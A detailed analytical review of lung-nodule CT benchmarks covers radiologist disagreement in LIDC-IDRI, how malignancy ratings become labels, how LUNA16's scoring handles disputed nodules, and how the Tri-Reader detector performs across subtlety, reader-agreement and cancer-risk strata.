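Full agreement rose from 34% to 46%, but much of that increase comes from a shorter list. Twelve lesions that only one radiologist had called nodules dropped out, while the number that at least two radiologists called nodules stayed at 42. If all 71 lesions had stayed on the list, full agreement would have risen only to 38%.

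The pilot also measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. If two readers agree on a share p of cases and would agree on a share c by chance, kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c). It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The average kappa across pairs of readers rose from 0.25 after the blinded reading to 0.39 after the unblinded one.

Because each radiologist worked alone, they could also revise their marks in opposite directions. For 29 lesions, the only reader who had marked the lesion removed the mark after seeing that nobody else had made one, while at least one other reader saw that mark and added their own.

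Some of the disagreement in the full collection is about size. All four radiologists marked 1,547 of the 2,669 lesions as nodules, but for 619 of these they disagreed about whether the nodule was above or below 3 mm.

Anyone testing a detector on this collection has to choose how many of the four radiologists must have marked a lesion for it to count. Armato and colleagues left that choice to users, and the resulting list can range from 928 lesions, marked by all four, to 2,669, marked by at least one. A detector that finds 95% of the unanimous nodules and 60% of the others would have a sensitivity of 95% on the short list and about 72% on the long one. LUNA16, the benchmark built on these marks, uses its own threshold.

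### Disagreement about subtlety and malignancy

Radiologists who agree that a lesion is a nodule can still rate it very differently. Li, Kim and colleagues, who trained neural networks to predict the ratings, list all four radiologists' scores for ten nodules. One nodule has subtlety ratings of 5, 4, 2 and 3. Another was easy for all four to see, with subtlety ratings of 5, 5, 4 and 5, but its malignancy ratings are 5, 3, 3 and 1, meaning that one radiologist thought cancer highly likely and another thought it highly unlikely.

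*Measuring Interobserver Disagreement in Rating Diagnostic Characteristics of Pulmonary Nodule* covers 1,880 nodules from the whole collection. For each nodule and each feature, it works out the average difference between the radiologists' ratings. It then makes a histogram of these differences across all the nodules and takes the mean:

D = (1/L) × Σ k·p(k)

Here p(k) is the share of nodules at level k of disagreement, and L is a constant that scales the result. D is zero if all readers of each nodule gave it the same rating. D was highest for subtlety (0.2341), followed by margin (0.2228), sphericity (0.2174), malignancy (0.2144), lobulation (0.1943), spiculation (0.1616), texture (0.1351), calcification (0.0393) and internal structure (0.0052). If L is the widest possible gap, four points on a five-point scale, then two readers typically differed by about 0.9 of a point on both subtlety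 and malignancy.

Unlike kappa, this measure does not correct for chance, so it overstates agreement on features that hardly vary. Of the 3,091 ratings for internal structure, 3,075 are "soft tissue", so two readers would nearly always match by chance. Subtlety and malignancy ratings are more spread out, which leaves more room to differ. The ranking therefore does not prove that radiologists are worse at judging subtlety than texture. Still, a gap of nearly a full point on a five-point scale is a problem for anyone who wants to sort nodules into groups.

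Noisy ratings tend to shrink the differences in measured sensitivity between strata. Suppose a detector finds 95% of nodules that are truly easy to see and 40% of those that are truly hard. If one in five nodules in the "subtle" group is really an easy one, the measured sensitivity for that group is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 95% = 51%, which is 11 points higher than the detector's sensitivity for truly hard nodules. Averaging several readers' ratings reduces the noise, but 777 of the lesions have ratings from only one reader.

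Merging ratings into fewer classes does not reliably reduce disagreement. For margin, disagreement fell to 0.1693 when the study merged 1 with 2 and grouped 3, 4 and 5 together, but rose to 0.2774 when it grouped 3 with 1 and 2 instead. Researchers also have to choose where to cut the scale when they turn malignancy ratings into labels.

### How ratings become labels

Software that estimates whether a nodule is cancer needs examples labelled benign or malignant, but for most of its nodules LIDC-IDRI has only radiologists' opinions. Researchers commonly treat ratings of 1 and 2 as benign and 4 and 5 as malignant, and often leave out the 3s. *Using Deep Learning for Classification of Lung Nodules on Computed Tomography Images* labelled nodules this way in 2017. *Efficient pulmonary nodules classification using radiomics and different artificial intelligence strategies* used only 551 of the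 1,018 scans because many nodules were rated 3, radiologists disagreed, or coordinates were missing. That left 506 nodules labelled benign and 501 labelled malignant.

Guo, Yu and Yin still followed this practice in *Fusion of Radiomics and Gated Graph Attention Network* (August 2026). They tested their software on LIDC-IDRI nodules that at least three radiologists had assessed, using each nodule's median rating (the middle one, or the average of the middle two if there are four). They counted a median of 2 or less as benign and 4 or more as malignant, and left everything between out of the score, including medians of 2.5 and 3.5. The nodule rated 5, 3, 3 and 1 has a median of 3, so this rule would drop it just as it would drop one that all four readers rated 3.

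The number of nodules lost this way is large. Firmino, Angelo and colleagues (2016), in *Computer-aided detection (CADe) and diagnosis (CADx) system for lung cancer*, published the counts for 1,109 nodules from 420 randomly chosen scans:

| Malignancy rating | Nodules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1, highly unlikely | 196 | 18% |
| 2, moderately unlikely | 254 | 23% |
| 3, indeterminate | 323 | 29% |
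| 4, moderately suspicious | 167 | 15% |
| 5, highly suspicious | 169 | 15% |

Dropping the 3s would remove 323 of the 1,109 (29%). In the tally of 3,091 ratings, 3 is the most common malignancy rating and also makes up 29%. *Use of fractals in determining the malignancy degree of lung nodules* took one nodule from each of 100 patients, and 46 of those nodules were rated 3.

Nodules rated 3 were the hardest for the radiologists to judge by appearance, and software that works from the same images is likely to struggle with them too. Firmino and colleagues kept the 3s in and reported their system's AUC for each class. It was 0.91 for nodules rated 1, 0.80 for 2, 0.72 for 3, 0.67 for 4 and 0.83 for 5. Some of that dip occurs because a class in the middle of the scale has similar classes on both sides, while a class at the end has one on only one side. But leaving out the 3s also makes the 2s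 and 4s easier to classify, because it removes the nodules the software would most often confuse them with.

A hypothetical example shows how much leaving out indeterminate nodules can raise the AUC, the share of malignant–benign pairs that the software ranks correctly. Suppose the software ranks 95% of pairs correctly when both nodules look clear-cut and 65% when at least one is indeterminate. If 29% of malignant nodules and 29% of benign ones are indeterminate, both nodules are clear-cut in only about half of all pairs (0.71 × 0.71). The AUC is then about 0.80 on all nodules and 0.95 without the indeterminate ones.

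Researchers have a reason to drop nodules rated 3, because "indeterminate" gives no right answer to test the software against, and forcing those nodules into either class would add errors to the test. Researchers could fix this by finding out whether the nodules were benign or malignant. Until then, a score on the remaining 71% measures performance only on nodules that radiologists could already classify, while doctors would most want help with the others.

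### Opinion and outcome

LIDC-IDRI includes diagnoses for 268 of its 1,018 scans. Armato and colleagues collected them from biopsies, surgery, two years of stable images, or a change in the disease over time or with treatment, but did not match them to particular nodules. If a patient has lung cancer and three nodules, the record may not show which nodule was the cancer.

LUNA25, a public challenge for software that estimates the risk that a nodule is malignant, labels nodules by outcome instead of radiologists' opinions. Guo and colleagues describe a collection of 6,163 nodules on 4,069 scans of 2,120 patients. Tissue confirmed the malignant nodules, and the benign ones stayed stable over time, with a median follow-up of at least six years in the public part. These labels don't require a middle category, because even a nodule that puzzled every reader turned out to be cancer or not.

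Outcome labels also give a more realistic mix of benign and malignant nodules. Guo and colleagues kept 6,047 of the LUNA25 nodules, of which 539 (9%) were malignant. After they applied the median rule to LIDC-IDRI, 301 of the 616 remaining nodules (49%) counted as malignant.

Software trained on LUNA25 had an AUC of 0.891 on LUNA25 patients it had not seen and 0.702 on LIDC-IDRI, even though the LIDC-IDRI test left out the indeterminate nodules. The scanners, the patients and the meaning of "malignant" all differed between the datasets, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the labels. In some of the apparent errors on LIDC-IDRI, the software could have been right and the radiologists' median rating wrong.

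A test against outcomes can also measure radiologists' accuracy, which is impossible when their own opinions are the reference standard. LUNA25's *Reader Study* describes such a test, run by LUNA25's organisers. Seventy-five readers, from countries including Nigeria and Singapore, each gave 300 nodules a risk score from 0 to 100 and chose between routine screening, a short-term repeat scan and immediate investigation. Unlike the LIDC radiologists, they knew the patient's age and sex and the nodule's volume and diameter. The study ended in September 2025, and the organisers' account lists the readers but not their accuracy.

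*Beyond Size and Growth* (Bodard, Baudot and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI system with 20 radiologists on 481 patients from the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American study of CT screening. The radiologists' average AUC for identifying patients with cancer was 0.89, and the system's was 0.975. For patients whose largest relevant nodule was under 10 mm, the radiologists' AUC was 0.773 and the system's was 0.960, though only 11 of those patients had cancer. Thirteen of the 15 authors work for Median Technologies, which developed the system.

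Bodard and colleagues call the radiologists' assessments in LIDC-IDRI a "weak ground truth". Their own figures suggest that an expert's opinion predicts cancer far better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.89, but is less informative for small nodules. They also argue that because their system beats radiologists, it must beat any software trained on radiologists' opinions. That doesn't follow, because software trained on the pooled ratings of four people could be more accurate than any one of them.

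### What people find hard and what machines find hard

Splitting a detector's results by these subtlety ratings may not show where it fails, because the ratings describe what people find hard to see and software may fail for other reasons. In the comparison by Bodard and colleagues, radiologists overlooked 8.2% of the malignant nodules. The overlooked nodules averaged 7.3 mm across, and the AI system found all of them.

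Splitting sensitivity by subtlety tests whether the nodules that are hard for radiologists are also hard for the detector. If the detector's sensitivity is the same in all five groups, human difficulty does not predict its failures, which is a useful finding. On chest radiographs the two kinds of difficulty do overlap, since the software tested by Yoshida and colleagues and by Ohlmann-Knafo and colleagues also did worst on the faintest lesions.

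When software works as a second reader, human difficulty is also what determines how much it can help. If H is the doctor's sensitivity and R is the share of the doctor's misses that the software finds, their combined sensitivity, assuming the doctor accepts every correct mark, is

H + (1 − H) × R

In an invented set of 900 obvious and 100 subtle nodules, a doctor who finds 95% of the obvious ones and 40% of the subtle ones misses 45 obvious and 60 subtle nodules. Detector X finds 98% of the obvious nodules and 20% of the subtle ones, for an average of 90.2%. Detector Y finds 90% and 80%, for an average of 89.0%. If each detector does as well on the doctor's misses as on other nodules in the same group, X finds about 56 of the 105 missed nodules and Y about 89. Y would therefore help this doctor much more despite its lower average, which is clear only when sensitivity is reported separately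 for nodules that are easy and hard for humans to find.

This reply doesn't apply to software that reads scans alone, whose developers also need to look for weaknesses unrelated to human eyesight. Bodard and colleagues describe an intermediate case. Their system scored four of 19 malignant nodules under 10 mm too low to count as cancer, and three of those four were solid nodules attached to the lung's outer lining. Radiologists often judge such nodules benign too.

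A bigger problem with the LIDC-IDRI ratings is that the radiologists gave them after seeing one another's marks. A nodule that someone overlooked can seem obvious once a colleague has pointed to it. Ten times in the pilot study, a radiologist left a lesion unmarked in the blinded reading and then called it a nodule of 3 mm or more in the unblinded one. Armato and colleagues could not tell whether the radiologists had failed to see such lesions or had seen and dismissed them. The number of readers, out of four, who missed a nodule in the blinded phase would measure more directly how hard it was to find, but the consortium released only the final marks.

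## LUNA16: which nodules the benchmark score counts

LUNA16 (LUng Nodule Analysis 2016), a public competition run by researchers in Nijmegen and Turin, counts a LIDC-IDRI lesion as real only if at least three of the four radiologists marked it as a nodule of 3 mm or more. Developers still train and test detectors on its scans. Those scans contain 2,290 lesions that at least one radiologist marked as a nodule of 3 mm or more. Nearly half of them, 1,104, were marked by fewer than three radiologists and so have no effect on a LUNA16 score.

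### From 36,378 annotations to 1,186 nodules

The organisers used 888 of the 1,018 LIDC-IDRI scans. They dropped 121 with slices 3 mm or thicker, which show small nodules poorly, and nine with missing or unevenly spaced slices. The radiologists had made 36,378 annotations on the remaining scans, of which 19,004 were "non-nodule" marks and 11,509 were nodules under 3 mm. Setio and colleagues kept only the larger nodules. Several radiologists had often outlined the same nodule, so the team merged outlines that lay closer together than the sum of their radii.

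| Radiologists who marked the nodule | Nodules | Running total | Effect on the LUNA16 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 777 | 777 | Counts |
| Three | 409 | 1,186 | Counts |
| Two | 416 | 1,602 | None |
| One | 688 | 2,290 | None |

The cut-off also depends on how each radiologist measures the nodule. A nodule that two radiologists measure at 3.1 mm and the other two at 2.9 mm is left off the list, even though all four agree that it is a nodule.

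### What happens to a mark

A mark is a hit if it lies no further from a nodule's centre than the nodule's radius, which is 3 mm for a nodule 6 mm across. The list leaves out the 1,104 disputed nodules, the nodules under 3 mm and the non-nodules that the radiologists annotated. The organisers call these "irrelevant findings", and the scoring program discards marks on them. Any other mark is a false positive, and the final score is the CPM.

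Setio and colleagues give two reasons for discarding those marks. Irrelevant findings are real abnormalities that may matter for some other diagnosis, so a mark on one is not really a false alarm. Radiologists also disagree about what a nodule is, and ignoring the disputed lesions makes the score depend less on that disagreement.

Both are good reasons not to penalise a detector for marking a disputed lesion, but weaker reasons not to penalise it for missing one. The rule penalises neither, so a detector that found all 1,104 disputed nodules could get the same LUNA16 score as one that found none.

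There is also a case for ignoring the misses. Many of the 688 lesions with a single vote may not be nodules, since the other radiologists had usually seen the mark in the second reading and did not agree. That argument is much weaker for the 416 lesions on which the radiologists split two against two.

Readers also disagree with themselves. *LUCQUE* (2026), which describes a lung screening dataset from Québec, reports that one reader who read the same scans twice marked 56 nodules both times, 6 only the first time and 21 only the second. When two readers read the same scans, they agreed on 32 nodules, while one marked 29 more and the other 7 more. Some lesions marked by only one reader are therefore probably real nodules that the others missed.

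### How much the disputed nodules change the result

Suppose a detector finds 95% of the 1,186 nodules that count toward the LUNA16 score and half of the 1,104 that don't. It would find about 1,127 of the first group and 552 of the second, or 1,679 of all 2,290. Its sensitivity would be 95% on the nodules that count and 73% on the full set.

A real detector shows a similar drop. Jacobs, van Rikxoort and colleagues (2015), in *Computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules*, tested three older detectors on the same 888 scans. The best was Herakles, a prototype from the German company MeVis, which part-funded the study. They counted only the 777 unanimous nodules as real, and Herakles found 636 of them. They also listed where its other marks fell, and combining those counts with Setio and colleagues' totals gives its sensitivity at each level of agreement:

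| Radiologists who marked the nodule | Found by Herakles | Sensitivity at this level | Sensitivity on all nodules down to this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 636 of 777 | 82% | 82% |
| Three | 254 of 409 | 62% | 75% |
| Two | 208 of 416 | 50% | 69% |
| One | 219 of 688 | 32% | 58% |

The lower three rows count marks rather than nodules, so they may be slightly too high if two marks fell on one nodule. Even so, the same software at the same threshold could have a sensitivity of 82% or 58%, depending on which list of nodules is used.

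The list also changes the false-positive rate. Jacobs and colleagues counted every mark outside the 777 nodules as false, including 254 marks on nodules that three of the four radiologists accepted. This gave 2,720 false positives, or 3.1 per scan. Under LUNA16's rule, only the 1,108 marks with no radiologist's annotation nearby would be false, or about 1.2 per scan.

Herakles made 3,356 marks. LUNA16 would count 890 as hits and 1,108 as false positives, and would discard the other 1,358, about 40%. The organisers' view that the discarded marks aren't errors is reasonable, but a doctor using the software would still have to look at them, so a LUNA16 false-positive rate understates how many marks need checking.

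### A recent detector on two lists

*Reconstruction Interval Z-Phase Dependence of AI Detection Sensitivity in CT Lung Nodule* (Soliman, 2026) suggests that the same effect applies to newer software. The study examined how the spacing between CT slices affects a neural network trained on LUNA16. At 1 mm spacing, the network found 346 of 408 nodules that all four radiologists had agreed on (84.8%). In Soliman's earlier analysis of 154 scans, sensitivity was 78.2% for nodules that three or more had agreed on. Soliman attributes the 6.6-point gap to the stricter list. For comparison, widening the spacing from 1 mm to 5 mm lowered the network's sensitivity by 13.2 percentage points.

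The gap is about what we would expect from Herakles's results. If the 154 scans had the same ratio of three-reader to four-reader nodules as LUNA16, the network must have found about 66% of the three-reader nodules, compared with 62% for Herakles.

But the two analyses differ in other ways. The later one reused the earlier detections and matched them to nodules by their order in the files, which Soliman says may have misaligned some results in scans with several nodules. The list of 408 is also surprisingly long, with 2.6 unanimous nodules per scan compared with 0.9 in LUNA16.

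Nodule size may be part of the explanation. Soliman tested the 408 nodules at three slice spacings, for 1,224 results, but the breakdown by nodule size covers only 924. The only reason Soliman gives for leaving a nodule out is an estimated diameter of zero. The LIDC files mark a nodule under 3 mm as a single point with no diameter, so about 100 of the 408 were probably nodules of this size, which LUNA16 ignores.

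Soliman also counted a detection as a hit if it lay within 15 mm of the nodule's centre, five times the distance LUNA16 allows for a 6 mm nodule. The network was trained on scans from the same database. Some of the 154 test scans may have been among them, which would raise both percentages.

The choice of scans can matter more than the choice of list. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested the same type of network on 21 LIDC-IDRI scans, with the same threshold and 15 mm limit, and found only 57 of 126 nodules (45.2%). Soliman's comparison therefore supports the direction of the effect but gives only a rough estimate of its size. The Herakles counts are better evidence because they come from one run on one set of scans.

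### The results of 2016

LUNA16 had two tracks, and in one of them teams submitted complete detectors. In the other, the organisers supplied 754,975 candidate locations, about 850 per scan, and teams only scored how likely each was to be a nodule. Older programs had generated the candidates, which covered 1,166 of the 1,186 nodules, so no entry in this track could exceed a sensitivity of 98.3%.

By the end of October 2016, the seven complete detectors had CPMs from 0.608 to 0.811, and the best of the five candidate-scoring systems had 0.908. Setio and colleagues then averaged the scores of several candidate-scoring systems. The best combination had a CPM of 0.952, with a sensitivity of 95.8% at 0.5 false positives per scan and 96.9% at 1.

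They also split the 1,186 nodules by texture, using the radiologists' ratings. Non-solid nodules are hazy throughout, and part-solid ones have a denser core. The table gives the CPM for five of the systems:

| System | Solid (933) | Part-solid (189) | Non-solid (64) | All (1,186) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUMedVis (supplied candidates) | 0.907 | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.908 |
| ZNET | 0.836 | 0.735 | 0.663 | 0.811 |
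| Aidence | 0.819 | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.807 |
| JianPeiCAD | 0.825 | 0.725 | 0.248 | 0.776 |
| VisiaCTLung | 0.775 | 0.652 | 0.033 | 0.715 |

VisiaCTLung, a commercial product from MeVis, failed almost completely on non-solid nodules, but a buyer could not tell this from its average score (CPM) of 0.715. The failure is unsurprising because its makers designed it for solid nodules. Non-solid nodules make up only 5% of the list, so if VisiaCTLung had done as well on them as on solid ones, its CPM would have risen only to about 0.755.

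JianPeiCAD and ZNET have similar overall scores but differ widely on non-solid nodules, and the gap is too large to be explained by the small sample of 64. CUMedVis, which started from the supplied candidates, has scores within half a point of one another on the three textures, so its average doesn't hide a weakness on any of them.

### Nodules that the four radiologists missed

Some of the software's false positives turned out to be real nodules. Setio and colleagues examined the 222 false positives from a combined system set to produce one for every four scans. Research scientists removed obvious mistakes, such as blood vessels and ribs, and marks that narrowly missed a lesion the radiologists had annotated. Four expert readers then independently judged the remaining 127. At least one reader accepted 108 as nodules of 3 mm or more, at least three accepted 69, and all four accepted 41.

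Of the 222 false positives, 69 (31%) were nodules by the benchmark's own three-of-four standard. Reclassifying them would cut the system's false-positive rate from 0.25 to 0.17 per scan but would hardly change its sensitivity, because 69 is small compared with the 1,186 nodules the benchmark already counts.

Jacobs and colleagues had already found the same thing. A researcher discarded the obvious errors among Herakles's 1,108 marks with no annotation nearby, leaving 269. All four radiologists accepted 45 of these as nodules of 3 mm or more, and 177 were accepted by at least one. The two studies are not fully independent, because Setio and colleagues reused the earlier readings for marks that appeared in both studies.

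Most of the 45 nodules were hard to see. A radiologist gave 32 of them (71%) a subtlety rating of 3 or lower, and 36 were smaller than 6 mm. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the original readers may have missed nodules partly because they viewed the scans only as horizontal slices.

Herakles missed 141 nodules that all four readers had marked. Only 33 of these (23%) were subtle, and 52 were larger than 8 mm. Some difference from the nodules that people missed is inevitable, because nodules that four people agree on are mostly easy to see. Still, the software missed many nodules that people found easy to see, and it caught faint ones that all four had overlooked.

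The missing nodules matter most when sensitivity is split by subtlety, because the subtlest nodules are the most likely to be missing from the list. Adding the nodules that software found would only partly fix this, since the list would still lack those that both people and software missed. It would also favour the detector that found them. Neither study established how many of the extra nodules were cancer, though ten of the 45 were calcified, which usually suggests a benign nodule.

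### Scores since then

The official LUNA16 rankings have not changed since January 2018. The best complete detector, from the team PAtech, has a CPM of 0.951, and the best candidate-scoring system has 0.968. A single complete detector matched the best 2016 combination of systems in little more than a year.

The organisers closed the competition because they no longer trusted some of the entries. In LUNA16's *Announcement (Sept 1, 2017)*, they wrote that quite a few recent submissions were "too good to be true". The answers were public, so teams had to follow a strict cross-validation procedure, training on nine tenths of the scans, testing on the remaining tenth, and retraining from scratch for each tenth. One team withdrew excellent results after finding that it had not reset its network between rounds, so the network had already been trained on scans used to test it.

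One of their checks used candidate locations that they knew were real nodules missing from the list. They became suspicious if a submission with a very high score rated these locations as almost certainly not nodules, because a detector that had really learned to recognise nodules should have rated them highly.

At the strictest of the seven false-positive rates, one for every eight scans, a detector is allowed 111 false positives across the 888 scans. If it confidently marked all 69 nodules that the original radiologists missed and the expert readers confirmed, those correct findings would use up 62% of that allowance. Near the top of the scale, a detector can therefore gain points by missing the same nodules the original radiologists missed.

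Setio and colleagues said they had released the extra nodules, but LUNA16's *Data* page still describes that file as "available soon", and the official list still has 1,186 entries. Van Ginneken, Setio and Jacobs (2018) left the scoring program online so developers could score their own systems, according to *Announcement (Jan 3, 2018)*.

Newer work uses parts of the benchmark, so figures labelled LUNA16 are not always comparable. *JECT* (2026), a study of how AI models learn from chest CT, uses 622 of the scans and averages sensitivity over the same false-positive range. But it scores small blocks of lung instead of marks, which it states is not the challenge's protocol.

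The organisers had wanted a successor with a secret test set. LUNA25 has a secret test set of 468 cases, but it tests estimates of cancer risk, not detection. *Designing UNICORN* (2026) describes a closer match, a benchmark for general-purpose medical AI that includes a nodule-finding task on routine hospital scans from Nijmegen and uses LUNA16's hit distance and CPM. Its designers cut the test set from 100 patients to 83 by keeping only scans on which at least three of five radiologists agreed that the nodule was there. That makes the reference standard more reliable, but it again removes cases on which the experts disagreed.

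## Tri-Reader: a CT nodule detector broken down by subtlety, size and cancer risk

A LUNA16 score measures how well a detector finds the nodules on one list, drawn from one collection. In January 2026 Fakrul Tushar and Joseph Lo of Duke University published Tri-Reader, a free set of programs for finding lung nodules on CT, and compared it with a detector trained only on LUNA16. They ran both on four test sets and split the results by subtlety, reader agreement, size, cancer risk and diagnosis.

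### The pipeline and its cancer filter

Tri-Reader uses two detection networks to mark possible nodules and score each mark. Another program outlines the lungs so that the pipeline can discard marks outside them. Two more networks estimate how likely each marked spot is to be cancer, and the pipeline drops any spot whose average estimate is below 0.10.

The two detection networks trained on Duke's own screening scans, LUNA16, LUNA25 and simulated scans of 174 virtual patients. One also trained on "hard negatives", places that an earlier network had repeatedly mistaken for nodules. The comparison detector trained only on LUNA16. *AI in Lung Health* (Tushar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Duke group built such a detector, a RetinaNet that draws a three-dimensional box around each suspected nodule and attaches a probability.

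The cancer filter affects every breakdown below. On the validation scans, it kept 397 of 417 cancers but only 725 of about 1,145 other candidates. Tri-Reader should therefore miss some benign nodules that a detector without the filter would mark. Tushar and Lo accept this because it leaves fewer marks to check.

### Four test sets

Two of the four test sets, one public and one private, come from Duke's lung screening programme. The others are LNDb, from Portugal, and IMD-CT, from China. Both Duke sets resemble part of Tri-Reader's training data, while the other two are new to it.

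| Test set | Detector | CPM (95% interval) | Found at any confidence | Marks per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke, public (198 scans, 294 nodules) | LUNA16-trained | 0.57 (0.53–0.62) | 283 (96%) | 23.1 |
| | Tri-Reader | 0.62 (0.58–0.67) | 282 (96%) | 13.0 |
| Duke, private (419 scans, 651 nodules) | LUNA16-trained | 0.53 | 617 (95%) | 22.3 |
| | Tri-Reader | 0.59 | 610 (94%) | 12.4 |
| LNDb (155 scans, 377 nodules) | LUNA16-trained | 0.51 (0.46–0.56) | 321 (85%) | 19.3 |
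| | Tri-Reader | 0.47 (0.42–0.52) | 297 (79%) | 11.3 |
| IMD-CT (2,032 scans, 2,032 nodules) | LUNA16-trained | 0.63 (0.62–0.65) | 1,874 (92%) | 13.9 |
| | Tri-Reader | 0.73 (0.72–0.75) | 1,870 (92%) | 6.7 |

A nodule counts as "found at any confidence" if any mark hit it, however low the score, and some of these hits scored only 0.02. To benefit from them, a doctor would have to look through 7 to 23 marks on every scan, far more than the 1 to 4 false positives per scan that most commercial products produced when van Ginneken and colleagues surveyed them. On the Chinese scans, the two detectors found almost the same number of nodules at any confidence, but at one false positive per scan, Tri-Reader found 80% and the LUNA16-trained detector found 66%.

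On the Portuguese scans, Tri-Reader found 24 fewer nodules than the other detector. It found 27 fewer under 6 mm, five more from 6 to 10 mm, and two fewer above 10 mm. Tushar and Lo call the two detectors equivalent, and the intervals for their CPMs do overlap.

The average also depends heavily on which datasets it includes. When Tushar and Lo tuned the first detection stage, its CPM was 0.65 on Duke validation scans, 0.78 on LUNA16 and 0.97 on simulated nodules. The three together gave 0.80, well above the Duke result and well below the simulated one.

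### Subtlety on the Portuguese scans

One to three radiologists, from a group of five, annotated each LNDb scan. The rating scheme, set out in LNDb's *Data Description*, follows LIDC-IDRI. *LNDb v4* (Ferreira, Sousa and colleagues, 2024) added nodules from the hospital's written reports. Tushar and Lo kept only nodules that appeared both in a reader's annotations and in a report, so a nodule that the reporting doctor had overlooked or thought not worth mentioning could not count as a miss for the detector. The remaining 377 nodules were fairly easy to see, with a median subtlety rating of 4.

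The nodules that the detectors found had a mean rating of 4.06, and those they missed had a mean of 3.15. To judge whether a gap of 0.91 is large, Tushar and Lo used Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two means by the typical spread within the groups:

d = (mean of found − mean of missed) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, an average of the two groups' standard deviations that gives more weight to the larger group. It was about 1.03 points, so d is 0.88, a large difference by convention (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large). If the ratings followed bell curves with equal spread, a randomly chosen found nodule would be rated higher than a randomly chosen missed one about 73% of the time.

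Because d has no units, it can be compared across features measured on different scales. Subtlety had the largest d, followed by the malignancy rating (0.66), diameter (0.60), lobulation (0.53) and spiculation (0.42). On average, the missed nodules were fainter than the detected ones, smaller (4.1 mm across against 6.5 mm) and less suspicious (a malignancy rating of 1.85 against 2.50). Tushar and Lo conclude that visibility is the main driver of detection. The comparison is not enough to show this, because it takes one feature at a time and small nodules also tend to be faint.

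Cohen's d does not give the sensitivity at each grade, which a hospital would want, but a rough conversion is possible if the bell-curve assumption holds. The odds of a miss then rise by a factor of e^(0.91/1.03²), or about 2.3, for each grade down the scale. With the 174 misses and 957 hits in the analysis, sensitivity would be about 95% for grade 5, 89% for grade 4, 77% for grade 3, 58% for grade 2 and 37% for grade 1. These are estimates, since real ratings are whole numbers that stop at 5. They count detections at any confidence, so all five would be lower at a usable threshold.

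Tushar and Lo describe the analysis as pooling two detectors, but its 957 hits and 174 misses add up to 1,131, three times the 377 nodules. The two detectors in the table above account for 618 hits and 136 misses, so a third must have found 339 nodules and missed 38. The link with subtlety was stronger for each of the two named detectors (d = 0.94 for the LUNA16-trained one and 1.00 for Tri-Reader) than in the pooled analysis. Counting each nodule three times also makes the p-values smaller than they should be.

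### Reader agreement

Tushar and Lo also grouped the Portuguese nodules by how many radiologists had read the scan and how many of them had marked the nodule.

| Readers who marked the nodule | Nodules | LUNA16-trained found | Tri-Reader found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only reader | 206 | 155 (75%) | 136 (66%) |
| One of two | 24 | 23 (96%) | 24 (100%) |
| Both of two | 106 | 103 (97%) | 99 (93%) |
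| Two of three | 9 | 9 (100%) | 8 (89%) |
| All three | 32 | 31 (97%) | 30 (94%) |

Only one radiologist read the scans containing the 206 nodules in the first row, so no other reader could agree or disagree. The results look similar to those of the older detector Herakles, which was less sensitive to nodules that fewer radiologists had marked, but they don't show the effect of reader disagreement. Each detector found 32 of the 33 nodules that readers did disagree on.

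So agreement does not explain the low sensitivity in the first row, which accounts for 70 of Tri-Reader's 80 misses. These nodules may have been smaller or fainter than the rest. A second opinion on the same scans would show whether they were also more doubtful.

### Cancer risk on the Duke scans

Lung-RADS is the American College of Radiology's scheme for classifying lung screening findings. Its categories run from 1 (negative) to 4X (most suspicious), with earlier follow-up for higher categories. The table shows results on the private Duke set and excludes ten nodules that were in category 1 or had no category. The last column is the mean score Tri-Reader gave to the nodules it found.

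| Category | Nodules | LUNA16-trained found | Tri-Reader found | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, benign | 324 | 321 (99%) | 315 (97%) | 0.86 |
| 3, probably benign | 129 | 119 (92%) | 119 (92%) | 0.88 |
| 4A, suspicious | 89 | 76 (85%) | 74 (83%) | 0.89 |
| 4B, very suspicious | 75 | 70 (93%) | 70 (93%) | 0.92 |
| 4X, most suspicious | 24 | 21 (88%) | 22 (92%) | 0.98 |

Tri-Reader found 94% of nodules overall, but it missed 15 of 89 in category 4A, compared with 9 of 324 in category 2. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The gap also appears in the public Duke set, where Tri-Reader found 42 of 48 nodules in 4A and 150 of 152 in category 2. Tushar and Lo list 4A among the high-risk categories in which Tri-Reader performed strongly, although 4A was its weakest category in both sets.

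Tri-Reader found category 2 nodules most often but gave them the lowest mean score, while the few 4X nodules it found had a mean score close to 1. If a hospital raised the threshold to reduce false positives, Tri-Reader would probably lose a larger share of its category 2 detections than of its 4X detections, and the sensitivity gap between categories 2 and 4A might narrow.

Tri-Reader found 547 of 582 benign nodules (94.0%) and 63 of 69 cancerous nodules (91.3%). This gap could be due to chance. The 95% interval for sensitivity to cancerous nodules is 82–96%, which is too narrow because the 69 nodules came from only 41 patients. The LUNA16-trained detector found the same number of cancerous nodules and seven more benign ones, as we would expect if Tri-Reader's filter were dropping unsuspicious spots.

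Whether sensitivity is higher for cancers or for benign nodules also depends on the score threshold. The lowest score for any cancer that Tri-Reader found was 0.29, while some benign nodules scored 0.02. At a threshold of 0.20, which Tushar and Lo chose for the first stage, all 63 cancers would still count as found. If just 16 of the 547 benign nodules scored below 0.20, sensitivity would be higher for cancers.

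### The opposite direction in China

On the Chinese scans, 15.2% of the 434 benign nodules and 5.8% of the 1,598 malignant ones were missed, a gap far too large to be chance. These percentages imply 158 or 159 misses in total, which fits the LUNA16-trained detector (158) better than Tri-Reader (162). Both detectors probably missed a larger share of the benign nodules, since the filter works against them.

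The benign nodules in the two datasets are different. Duke's come from screening smokers and former smokers, and most are small. In the Chinese set, every patient has one nodule that doctors could not confidently classify. Of these nodules, 79% were cancer, the average diameter is 30 mm, and none is under 6 mm. A benign nodule had to look worrying to be included, and some may have been large, irregular patches unlike the nodules used to train detectors.

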